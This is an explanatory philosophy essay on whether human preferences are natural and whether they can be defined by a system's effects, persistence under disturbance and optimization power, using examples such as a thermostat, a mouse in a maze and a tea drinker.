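# Can human preferences be explained naturalistically, and can they be defined by their effects on the world?

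## What is a preference, and what would make it natural or magical?

A preference is an attitude that ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, decision theorists use them to work out what it is rational to do, and some moral philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. These fields agree reasonably well about how preferences relate to one another, but much less about what a preference is. On one view, a preference is an ordinary feature of a physical system, and an observer can identify it from what the system tends to bring about. Critics reply that on this view too many things have preferences, or that the view leaves open which of several preferences a person has, or that it omits the feelings and reasons that make something a preference.

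### Nora orders tea

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Suppose she orders tea at a café that also sells coffee and bottled water.

Nora's desire for tea is an attitude towards one thing. The desire comes with a set of responses: she tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge if she doesn't get one, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be good now. Philosophers of desire mostly argue about which of these responses are the desire and which are by-products. The word "desire" may also cover more than one state. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book on how people explain actions, Carruthers separates desires that involve feeling from goals, and complains that many philosophers conflate the two.

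Nora may want coffee too, but her preference is the further fact that she ranks tea above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's evaluation of one item in comparison with another. On one popular view, this comparison follows from the strength of the agent's desires, so Nora prefers tea because she wants it more strongly than coffee. An advantage of this view is that a handful of desires would explain a huge number of preferences. But people often know which of two things they would rather have without much idea how strongly they want either, which is some reason to think that the comparison is more basic than the strength of the desires.

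What Nora does at the counter is make a choice, and a choice is an event. The preference was there before she walked in. Choices also depend on beliefs, so she might order tea only because she thinks the espresso machine is broken. Even where beliefs are not the problem, the two can come apart. Erna, a polite dinner guest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, declines the last apple in the fruit basket and goes without. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Anyone who reads her preferences straight off her choices will conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. The obvious diagnosis is that she likes apples and dislikes taking the last piece of fruit, but that is already a claim about what lies behind the choices. People also have preferences where they have no choice at all, for instance about which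 prize they win in a lottery. (Some economists, following a 1938 proposal by Paul Samuelson, have defined preference by choice anyway.)

Erna's case also shows that how the options are described matters. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to light a fire or build a shelter. Most philosophers therefore say that people rank states of affairs, such as sitting in a warm room, and that their preferences among goods follow from these rankings.

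Preferring tea is also different from thinking tea better in some impersonal sense. Nora can prefer tea and still grant that coffee is just as good a drink. Moral cases are harder. It seems possible to judge that going to the school's parents' meeting would be the good thing to do and still prefer to stay at home, but on one reading, Socrates held that wanting something is the same as thinking it good.

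### Rankings and numbers

Write A ≻ B for "Nora strictly prefers A to B". Theorists usually give her preferences three formal properties.

- Asymmetry: if A ≻ B, then it is not the case that B ≻ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. The full version covers indifference as well.
- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.

Asymmetry is more or less part of what "preference" means, but people argue about the other two. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to get C, pays to get B, and pays to get A back. She now has the same stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. This works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, which a real collector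 might not do. Transitivity is harder to defend for indifference. Nobody can taste the difference between a coffee with 500 grains of sugar and one with 501, so a drinker could be indifferent at every step from no sugar to 999 grains and still clearly prefer one end to the other.

Completeness fails more clearly, because someone may have no answer to whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct, even after reflection.

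If a person's ranking of a few options is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. Suppose Nora ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. We can give each drink one point for every drink on the menu that she likes no better than it, including itself, so tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. This assignment is a utility function, u, which means that A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B). The method depends on transitivity. Because Nora prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers it to everything she likes no better than coffee, so tea gets every point that coffee gets, plus one for itself. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 100, 7 and −2 would represent the same ranking.

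To make the sizes mean something, theorists bring in gambles, an approach that Frank Ramsey pioneered and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Suppose Nora is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives her tea with probability 0.8 and water with probability 0.2. Fix tea at 1 and water at 0. The utility of coffee must then equal the average value of the gamble:

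u(coffee) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

So the step from water to coffee is four times the step from coffee to tea, given some further assumptions about how she ranks gambles.

Earlier economists mostly thought that people prefer X to Y because X yields more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough, and economists began to use utility to represent preferences instead of pleasure. On this usage, tea has the higher number because Nora prefers it, so the number can't explain her preference. The formal properties don't settle what a preference is either, because "heavier than" is also asymmetric and transitive but isn't a preference. The dispute is over which facts about Nora make it true that she ranks the drinks as she does.

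### What naturalists claim

Naturalism about preferences is the view that having a preference consists wholly in facts of the kind the sciences study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the broader term "naturalism" has no very precise meaning, and only a minority of philosophers are happy to call themselves non-naturalists. People who disagree a good deal about preferences may therefore all call themselves naturalists.

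The main argument is about cause and effect. Nora's preference helps move her arm towards the cup. As far as science can tell, every physical effect has a fully physical cause, in this case nerve firings and muscle contractions. If her preference were separate from those physical causes, the movement would have two independent sets of causes, each enough on its own to produce it, and so would every other deliberate movement. That is hard to believe, so her preference isn't separate from the physical causes.

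The premise about physical causes is empirical, and scientists did not always accept it. Early Newtonians were willing to posit mental forces alongside gravity and magnetism. After physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, fewer kinds of mental force remained plausible. Twentieth-century research on nerve cells then found no effect that ordinary physical forces could not explain.

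Naturalists can accept "not separate" and still disagree about preferences. Some are reductionists, who identify preferences with something that a science describes in other terms. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, for example, identifies desires with the brain's mechanisms of reward-based learning. Others think identity is too strong a claim, because a creature with a very different brain could presumably prefer tea to coffee too. They say that each preference is realised by some physical arrangement, which can differ from case to case. Eliminativists hold that there are no preferences, and that a mature science will drop the notion, just as science dropped Thor's anger as an explanation of thunder.

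Dualists reject all of this. Robinson and Weir's *Dualism* (2025) describes dualism in general as the view that some domain contains two fundamental kinds, here the mental and the physical. The Encyclopedia of Neuroscience's *Dualism (Property Dualism, Substance dualism)* describes a weaker and a stronger form. Property dualists think mental properties don't reduce to physical ones, though a single brain may have both. Substance dualists, most famously Descartes, think the thing that has the mental properties is itself distinct from the body.

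### Three things "magical" can mean

"Magical" is mostly a word that naturalists use for their opponents' views, and it conflates three claims of very different strength.

The boldest view, which serious philosophers do defend, is that preferences need something non-physical. Swinburne (2009), in *Substance dualism*, argues that a full history of the world must include mental events and mental substances as well as physical events. He defines a mental event as one to which its subject has privileged access. Nora's preference would presumably qualify, since she can know about it in a way the waiter can't. On the version that Zimmerman (2005) describes in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, every person has or is a soul, which is somehow responsible for that person's mental life. A dualist of this sort has to answer the argument from cause and effect. She can deny that physical causes suffice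 to move Nora's arm, but then she disagrees with the physiologists. Or she can deny that the preference moves it, as Leibniz did for mental events generally, but then it is unclear what the preference explains.

This boldest claim is also the one that best fits the definition of the supernatural that Eliezer Yudkowsky adopts from Richard Carrier in *Excluding the Supernatural*. A supernatural explanation appeals to mental things that do not reduce to nonmental ones. Yudkowsky's example is the idea that water rolls downhill because it wants to be lower. By this definition, a naturalistic account of preference has to end in parts and processes that don't themselves prefer anything.

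A more modest claim, which doesn't require a soul, is that a preference involves an experience or a reason that no physical description captures. Galen Strawson holds part of this view. He argues that nothing can be a desire without consciousness, and that a creature able to feel pleasure and displeasure but with no disposition to act would still have desires. The full claim also requires the property dualist's thesis that experience does not reduce to the physical, though Strawson himself is a materialist. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) sets out the opposing tradition, which characterises desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, rather than by any particular feeling.

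T. M. Scanlon approaches the same claim through reasons. For him, one important kind of desire consists in having one's attention drawn repeatedly to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. He treats the idea of a reason as basic and doesn't try to define it in scientific terms. A naturalist can fairly reply that the theory is about considerations that *seem* to be reasons, and that a brain might represent something as a reason whether or not irreducible reasons exist.

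Someone who calls preferences mysterious may only mean that nobody understands them well yet, and a naturalist can agree with that. One reader, commenting on *Excluding the Supernatural*, argued that calling a thing supernatural always just means that it has no explanation. The reader was thinking of a speaker who said that migrating cells in a fetus have an innate fate or desire to reach the right place. The reader may be right about that speaker, but not in general. After physicists accepted the conservation of energy, many people who believed in special mental forces also accepted that such forces would obey strict laws, so they thought preferences were non-physical but could be studied scientifically. Gaps in what neuroscientists can explain today are also not evidence for a soul.

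### Five tests for an account of preference

Philosophers have no agreed checklist for theories of preference. The five questions below are one way to organise the dispute. They draw on recurring objections in the literature, but none of the writers above proposed them as a set. Someone who weighs them differently could reach a different verdict.

1. *Does the account count the right things as having preferences?* The simplest action-based theory holds that an organism desires whatever it is disposed to bring about. (A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and it exists even when the conditions don't arise.) It follows that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, which is absurd. Theories can also err by being too strict. If wanting something means believing it good, then a rat with no concept of goodness can't want to get away from a cat.

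2. *Does it allow for preferences that fail to be satisfied?* Janet, another character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, craves a yellow mango, has none in the house and isn't willing to go shopping. She wants it all the same. An appeal to dispositions handles her easily, since she would get a mango if it were more convenient. It has more trouble with someone who wishes never to have been born, because there is nothing that person could do about it. Defenders of action-based theories sometimes say that this is a mere wish and not a desire.

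3. *Does it fix one preference rather than its rivals?* A commenter on *Secrets of the eliminati*, a blog post about doing without goals in explaining behaviour, imagines watching expert games of Connect Four with no idea what counts as winning, and asks whether the moves alone would give away the players' goal. For human beings, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* gives a discouraging answer. A superintelligent AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could still conclude that humans are fully rational, and according to the post it "would not be wrong". On that reading, what looks like a blunder is just what the person preferred.

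4. *Does it explain behaviour or only redescribe it?* "She ordered tea because she prefers tea" is informative only if preferring tea amounts to more than ordering it. Carolyn Morillo argues on these grounds that desires must be distinct from actions, since they explain actions in a non-trivial way. Don Ross sets a different bar: it is enough if talk of preferences picks out real patterns that help to explain and predict behaviour and that a purely physical description would miss.

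5. *Does it capture why preferences matter?* Most people think it counts against doing something to Nora that she would much prefer otherwise. Nobody thinks the same about every tendency of every object. Even philosophers who tie welfare to preferences rarely count all of them. Richard Arneson's version counts those a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed. An account could do well on the other four questions and still give no hint of why it is bad to frustrate a preference. A naturalist might accept that result and look for the moral importance somewhere else, perhaps in felt preferences, the ones their holders consciously experience.

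## How can a preference be defined by its effects on the world?

If naturalists are right, an account of preference must ultimately explain it in terms of things that don't have preferences. Effects are an obvious candidate. Under the definition by effects, a system prefers what it tends to bring about across varied circumstances and despite obstacles. The definition gives absurd results without the qualification about circumstances and obstacles.

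### Goals as whatever happens more often

A participant in a 2013 online debate about artificial intelligence proposed defining goals as the circumstances that occur more often when a given intelligence is around. The writer wanted people to think about a machine's effects on everything around it rather than picture its desires as urges that it feels.

One way to write this down, for a system S and an outcome Y, is as a difference between two probabilities:

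P(Y with S) − P(Y without S)

If the difference is positive, Y counts as a goal of S. The comparison has to be about cause and effect. Fires are more common on streets with firefighters, but only because firefighters go to fires. We need to compare a street with firefighters to the same street, on the same night, without them.

Take an electric heater with a thermostat, whose owner has set it to 20 degrees. (Whether a heater really has preferences is a separate question. It makes a convenient test case because nobody is tempted to wonder how it feels.) Suppose the room stays near 20 degrees on 95 winter days out of 100 with the heater, and on 10 out of 100 without it. The difference is

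0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

so a room near 20 degrees is a goal of the heater. So far, so good. But the thermostat also contains a relay, a small switch that clicks whenever the heater turns on or off. Suppose it clicks at least once on all 100 days with the heater, and of course on none of the days without it. The difference for clicking is

1.00 − 0 = 1.00

By this measure, clicking is more of a goal than warmth. The measure has the same problem with Nora, the tea drinker from the café. Her visit makes it more likely that someone drinks tea, and also that a wet teabag ends up on a saucer.

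The writer in the 2013 debate also gave a fuller version, in which "X wants to do Y" means that X's specific features tend to result in Y when X's influence is relatively large and direct. This version still implies that the heater wants to click, because its influence on its own relay is about as large and direct as possible.

The meaning of "without" is also unclear. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse in a grid with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes. If "without" means taking the mouse away, then the mouse raises the probability of a mouse in the black hole from 0 to 1, so falling in counts as its goal. If "without" means the same mouse moving at random, the probability is 1 for both the actual mouse and the random one, so the difference is 0. The random mouse seems the better comparison, since we want to know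 what the animal's way of behaving adds, and its mere presence has many other effects.

For the heater, the equivalent baseline would be a heater that switches on and off at random. This rules out the click as a goal, because a randomly switching heater clicks too, but it doesn't rule out every side effect. With a working thermostat, the household will nearly always use more electricity on cold days than on mild ones, while with random switching this would happen only about half the time. The difference is large and positive, even though high electricity use on cold days is not what the heater is steering towards. Comparing frequencies, even against a better baseline, is therefore not enough to distinguish a target from its by-products.

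### From guided torpedoes to persistence

The temperature seems special because the heater brings it back when something disturbs it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) based an account of purpose on this kind of correction. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about systems that reduce the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one.

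Rosenblueth and his co-authors called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They admitted that this was vague. Their examples are clearer:

- Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose in its movements at all.
- A clock has a purpose for its designer, but it runs in an orderly way without working towards any final condition.
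- A gun is useful for hitting things, but someone can just as well fire it at random.
- A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose built into its own behaviour.

The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the target ship indicate how far off course the torpedo is, and its steering reduces that error. In the heater, the error is the gap between 20 degrees and the thermometer reading. Both devices respond to the present error, so neither requires the future to act on the past. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, the study of purposes, had fallen into disrepute because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects.

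Negative feedback doesn't guarantee success either. A machine chasing a moving light may turn too far, get a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot by more in the other direction, and eventually miss the light altogether. The 1943 paper compares this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. On this account he has a purpose even though he fails to achieve it, and an account of preference should allow for such failures.

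*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that a healthy person lifting a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions. The contractions differ from one occasion to the next, but the glass still reaches her mouth. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) defines an organism's behaviour as some consequence of its movements acting together with unpredictable disturbances, rather than as the movements alone. To find out what an animal is doing, an observer should therefore look for a result that stays the same while the movements vary.

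The 1943 account was meant to study objects purely from the outside, by relating inputs to outputs, but whether signals from a target guide an object depends partly on the object's internal workings. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, classify the account as one about internal mechanisms. Later writers separated the observable pattern from the mechanism. In the 1950s, the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite looked for flexible behaviour that reaches the same goal under different conditions. People also built machines to show this pattern. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes the Homeostat, which W. Ross Ashby built in 1947 from four connected units. The units settled into a pattern of electrical currents that the machine would maintain against outside disturbances.

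Lee and McShea split the pattern into two properties, drawing on Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. For example, a homing torpedo that follows the noise of passing whales off course turns back towards the ship once the whales have gone. *Plasticity* is the tendency to find a path to the goal from various starting points, such as south or west of the ship. Plasticity also helps with an awkward case from the 1943 paper, a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim. The strike lacks persistence, but if the frog had been sitting somewhere else, the snake would have struck there.

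Persistence and plasticity both come in degrees, and Lee and McShea worked out how to measure them. They measure persistence by how much more likely something is to move towards the goal than away from it, compared with chance. They measure plasticity by how much its path lengthens as it starts further from the goal, compared with the path of something that goes straight there. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant and on a human following a heat gradient, and concluded that persistence and plasticity are partly independent.

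The comparison with chance matters because, in one or two dimensions, something wandering at random will eventually reach any goal unless walls or repelling forces get in the way. So eventually reaching a goal from any starting point is too weak a condition to define a preference.

### Flint's optimizing system

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) combines these ideas in one definition. An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and that keeps doing so if something perturbs it along the way. The small set is the target set, and the larger one is the basin of attraction. If T is the target set and B is the basin, then:

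- from any starting configuration in B, the system tends to end up in T;
- if a perturbation moves the system to another configuration in B, it still tends to end up in T.

In the heated room, T contains the configurations in which the air is near 20 degrees. B contains many more, including ones in which the room is at 8 degrees, a guest has left the door open, or the sofa is against the other wall. Opening a window for ten minutes is a perturbation that keeps the room inside the basin. Cutting the power cable moves the room out of the basin, and the room then cools. So the definition doesn't require a system to withstand every perturbation, and a fuller description would list the ones it can withstand.

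Flint's definition covers the heater and the room together, without singling out one part as the optimizer. This is convenient when that part is hard to separate from the rest, but preferences belong to someone. We say that Nora prefers tea, not that Nora and the café do. Comparing what happens with and without each part helps a little in identifying the owner. If we replace the thermostat with a random switch, the room stops returning to 20 degrees, whereas replacing the lamp makes no difference. But removing the walls also stops the room from returning to 20 degrees, so the comparison only narrows down the possible owners, and we need another criterion to choose among them.

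### Disturbing the room and silencing the click

We can now distinguish the temperature from the click by interfering with each in turn. If we open the window, the temperature falls, so the heater stays on for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees. If we replace the relay with a silent electronic switch, the clicking stops, the room stays warm, and nothing the heater does brings the clicking back.

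| Outcome | Days with the heater | Days without it | Interference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room is near 20 degrees | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | Open a window for ten minutes | Heater runs longer, and the room returns to 20 degrees |
| Relay clicks | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Fit a silent switch | Clicking does not return |
| Heater uses electricity | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Bring in a second heater | Use falls and stays down |

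The same test works when nobody can guess the target by looking. In one computer demonstration, five numbers on a screen appear to behave identically, but only one is being controlled. A viewer can find it by jerking the mouse, which shifts all five numbers. The controlled number then returns to its path, while the others stay displaced.

It works on Nora too. If the waiter brings her coffee by mistake, she sends it back, and if the café has run out of tea, she tries the place next door. If the waiter clears away the wet teabag, she does nothing about it. (An earthquake also makes some outcomes more likely, and a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, so it remains to be seen how much this test lets in.)

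People defend the means to their goals as well as the goals themselves. Nora would also resist if someone tried to take her purse on the way to the café, but she doesn't want the purse for its own sake. To tell means from goals, we have to make the means unnecessary. If the café starts giving tea away, Nora can leave her purse at home and still get what she came for. The 2013 debate included a similar case of two machines that both paint everything blue. Given a button that makes everything look blue to people, one machine presses it and stops painting, while the other keeps painting, so painting was only a means for the first. In general, the goal that persists explains why the others come and go.

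So far this gives us goals, which are closer to desires than to preferences, because a preference compares two things. To get a ranking, we need situations in which the system could bring about either of two outcomes. On a very cold night, for example, the heater can't reach 20 degrees, but it runs at full power and holds the room at 17 when it could have let it fall to 12. So it ranks 17 above 12. On a sunny day the room is already at 26. The heater could push it to 30 but stays off, so it ranks 26 above 30. The ranking is incomplete, though, because the heater is never in a situation where it could bring about either 17 or 26, and nothing it does in other situations settles how it ranks them. This is a bit like the person who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda.

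### How precisely can a disturbance pick out a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that tests of this kind can't establish an objective goal. Suppose the mouse in the grid heads for a piece of cheese. It might be after this piece, any cheese, or just something to stop it being hungry. We could replace the cheese to find out, but there would always be another condition we could add to the description of the goal, such as whether cream cheese would do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that when we call something goal-directed, we only report how well a formal model fits it.

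I think a more limited conclusion is safer because the disturbances do settle some of these questions. The room returns to 20 degrees and the clicking doesn't come back, whichever model anyone prefers. If the mouse ignores cream cheese when it is hungry, then "anything to stop it being hungry" is wrong. The argument does show that a finite set of tests leaves some finer distinctions open. These could matter a good deal for a person, even if they matter little for a heater.

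Goals that nobody can reach are a different problem. According to Lee and McShea, the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people can search for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. Something that doesn't exist can't provide feedback. Defining the preference by a difference in probabilities also fails, because the chance of finding the Grail is 0 with or without the searcher. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where no route is better than another and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one walking at random.

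A defender of the definition can answer by considering circumstances that don't arise. We can ask whether the mouse would go to cheese if we put some in the grid, and whether the Grail searcher would change course if we gave her a forged map. On this reading, a goal is a disposition. This seems right to me, but it makes the definition less observational than it first appeared, because we now need to know what a system would do in situations that nobody may ever be able to set up.

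A system that pursues a goal badly can look like one that doesn't pursue it at all. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that might help. It estimates a system's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best that a system with those abilities could do, and compares this with what the system actually does. This would distinguish a mouse that can smell cheese and run towards it, but doesn't, from one that has no sense of smell.

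### Measuring optimization power

A system can also hit a target that is easy or hard to hit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of this. Start with a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. Then take minus the base-two logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached)

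Suppose a system reaches the fourth best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The share of outcomes at least that good is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the system has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Each extra bit halves that share, so reaching the second-best outcome would take 9 bits and the best would take 10. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

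Outcomes usually aren't equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the share with a default probability. This is the probability of doing at least as well if the system did nothing, or took some default action. The "without" probability from the start of this section is therefore back. For the heater, suppose the ranking puts a room near 20 degrees above everything else and treats all other temperatures as equally bad. The default probability is 0.10, so each success is worth

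−log₂(0.10) ≈ 3.3 bits

A failure is worth 0 bits, because every outcome ranks at least as high. The average over 95 successes and 5 failures is about 3.2 bits a day. The logarithm is also more sensitive than subtraction to how rarely the room would be near 20 degrees without heating. In a climate where that would happen on only one day in 1,000, the difference in probabilities would rise only from 0.85 to about 0.95, but a success would be worth about 10 bits instead of 3.3.

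The default is hard to choose, and one reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought choosing it was basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in the desert, but the measure reflects this only if we have already worked out how likely a taco is in each place. The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 post describes attempts to fix this with utilities, but one natural version gave very low scores as soon as someone added a terrible but impossible outcome to the list.

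The bigger problem for a definition of preference, though, is that the measure needs a ranking to start with. If we rank clicking above silence, the default probability of success is 0, and the heater gets an infinite score for clicking. If we rank any of the 1,024 outcomes first, whatever system produced it gets 10 bits. Using the measure to define preferences would be circular, because we need the preferences to calculate it.

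Yudkowsky argues that we should say a mind wants something only if this shortens our description of what happens. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. Specifying the string takes 30 bits. Saying that some mind wanted exactly that string doesn't shorten the description, because we still have to specify the string. But "the heater keeps the room near 20 degrees" is a short sentence that lets us predict hundreds of temperature readings.

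He therefore suggests using some of the evidence to infer the ranking, some to infer how powerful the system is, and the rest to check the resulting predictions. With the heater, we might use the first 30 days to work out that it tends to bring the room to 20 degrees. We could then open windows at unpredictable times over the next 70 days and see whether the room still returns to that temperature. This isn't circular, because the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

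He also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, and "it wants to come up heads" adds nothing. Talk of optimization is useful when we can't predict the steps in between but can predict a narrow result. For example, most people can't guess a chess champion's next move but expect the champion to win.

However, Yudkowsky himself says that this condition is about what observers know, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might be able to model a human being like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to talk about what the human wants. The condition is fine as a rule about when to use the word "preference", but it is odd as a definition, because whether Nora prefers tea shouldn't depend on how well someone else can model her neurons. The disturbance test does better here, since she would send back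 the coffee whether or not anyone could have predicted it from her brain.

### Defining things by what they do

In the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a more recent version of this approach. It first points out that a rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common on the inside, but are all engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. It treats intelligence in the same way, as anything that does the work of predicting and steering.

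This is the sort of definition a naturalist might want, because it explains how things made of different materials could share a preference without requiring an extra ingredient that all of them contain. But a preference is more like a car's direction of travel than like its engine, and we can't work out which way a particular car is going from what its engine does.

The supplement draws a similar line between predicting and steering. Predictions have to match a single reality, so two systems that start with the same information and get better at predicting the colour of the sky will tend to agree. But systems can get better at steering while still aiming for different outcomes, as skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. The destination is a free parameter, meaning that competence alone doesn't determine it. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite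 tastes, then ending up with a pineapple pizza is a success for Bob and a mistake for Alice. As with optimization power, we can't judge their steering until we know their preferences.

The supplement supports the split with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the work on gambles mentioned earlier. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities, which it uses to predict, and a utility function, which specifies the destination. Real minds fit this description less neatly. In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. Suppose that a rabbit then offers to fetch them for next to nothing, and the fox refuses out of pride. He should have paid the rabbit if he wanted the grapes, and he shouldn't have jumped if he didn't. No simple, fixed utility function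 fits both actions, so an observer who goes only by the fox's effects on the world can't tell whether he prefers having the grapes to going without.

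## Do rocks, thermostats and evolution have preferences on this definition?

An observer may not be able to tell what Aesop's fox prefers, but nobody doubts that he prefers something. It would be a more serious problem for the definition by effects if it also implied that earthquakes, bottle caps and rocks have preferences.

### Earthquakes, bottle caps and cooling tea

An earthquake makes rubble more likely. One participant in the 2013 debate objected that if preferences are just effects, we can talk as sensibly about an earthquake's preferences as about a machine's. The other agreed that we can, but said it isn't very useful. A bottle cap, an example from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, raises the same problem because it makes water more likely to stay in the bottle.

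Neither the earthquake nor the cap passes the disturbance test. If someone props up a wall halfway through the earthquake, the ground doesn't shake harder under that wall to make up for it. If someone unscrews the cap and pours out the water, the cap does nothing to get it back.

A rock and a cup of tea are harder cases for this definition. A rock in a box, in an otherwise empty universe, stays where it is, so it seems to have everything it wants. If Nora forgets her tea, it cools to the temperature of the café. If the waiter heats it up, it cools again, and if he drops in an ice cube, it warms up again. The tea therefore has persistence and plasticity, and it seems to prefer being at room temperature.

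Flint's definition of an optimizing system helps here, because it requires the target set to be small compared with the basin of attraction. We can measure how small:

degree of optimization = −log₂(size of target set ÷ size of basin)

The rock stays wherever we put it, so the only target it reaches from every starting configuration is the set of all configurations. The ratio is therefore 1, and the degree of optimization is 0. The tea's score depends on what we count. If we count the ways to arrange the molecules in the cup and the café with the same total energy, nearly all of them leave the tea and the air at about the same temperature, so the tea also scores about 0. If we count temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees instead, the band from 19 to 21 is a fiftieth of the range, and the tea scores between 5 and 6 bits.

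A more general objection is that we can also treat any system with outputs as if it were pursuing a goal, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any system, because whatever the system does is then the best it could do. A function that gives 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else also always fits. On this approach, a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

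### Does the goal make the description shorter?

The main reply is that we should talk about preferences only when doing so predicts behaviour better than a mechanical description of similar length. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer built it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and work out what it would rationally do, given them.

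*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this to a stone, a game-playing computer and a thermostat. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain that without mentioning what it wants. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. The thermostat is borderline, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

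Yudkowsky's message-length criterion makes this comparison exact. Under this criterion, describing a system's behaviour in terms of a goal must be shorter than any description that leaves the goal out. A message that fully records the behaviour has to state a theory of it and correct the theory's errors, and both parts add to the message's length in bits.

One example is a mouse in a maze of 64 squares with no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. The recipient already has a plan of the maze. On each turn the mouse tries to go north, south, east or west, and it may waste a turn pushing against a wall.

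- *Mechanical description.* We list what the mouse does in each of the 63 squares without cheese. Four options take 2 bits, so the list takes 126 bits.
- *Goal description.* Suppose it takes 40 bits to write "takes the shortest route to". Naming one of 64 squares takes another 6, which makes 46 bits.

The goal description is 80 bits shorter. If the mouse goes the wrong way in three squares, each correction adds 8 bits (6 for the square and 2 for the direction), so the total rises to 70, still well below the mechanical description's 126. If we instead move the cheese twice, the mechanical description needs two new lists and grows to 378 bits, while the goal description needs only the names of two more squares and grows to 58. This is why the definition by effects refers to varied circumstances.

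By contrast, a clockwork mouse that always pushes north can be described in a few bits as "always north", so a 40-bit description involving routes would be needlessly long. The real mouse might also be simpler than it looks. If "step towards the stronger smell" predicts every move, that rule could be as short as the goal description, and the mouse would be a borderline case like the thermostat. We could then block the smell and see whether the mouse finds the cheese from memory.

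Natural selection is harder to classify. If doctors treat an infection with an antibiotic, the bacteria decline, but resistant variants may spread until the population recovers. A biologist can often predict that resistance will appear without knowing which mutation will produce it, much as we can predict that AlphaGo will win without knowing its next move. In the 2013 debate, the participant who was willing to talk about an earthquake's preferences thought the intentional stance was useful for evolution too, even though evolution is as mindless as an earthquake.

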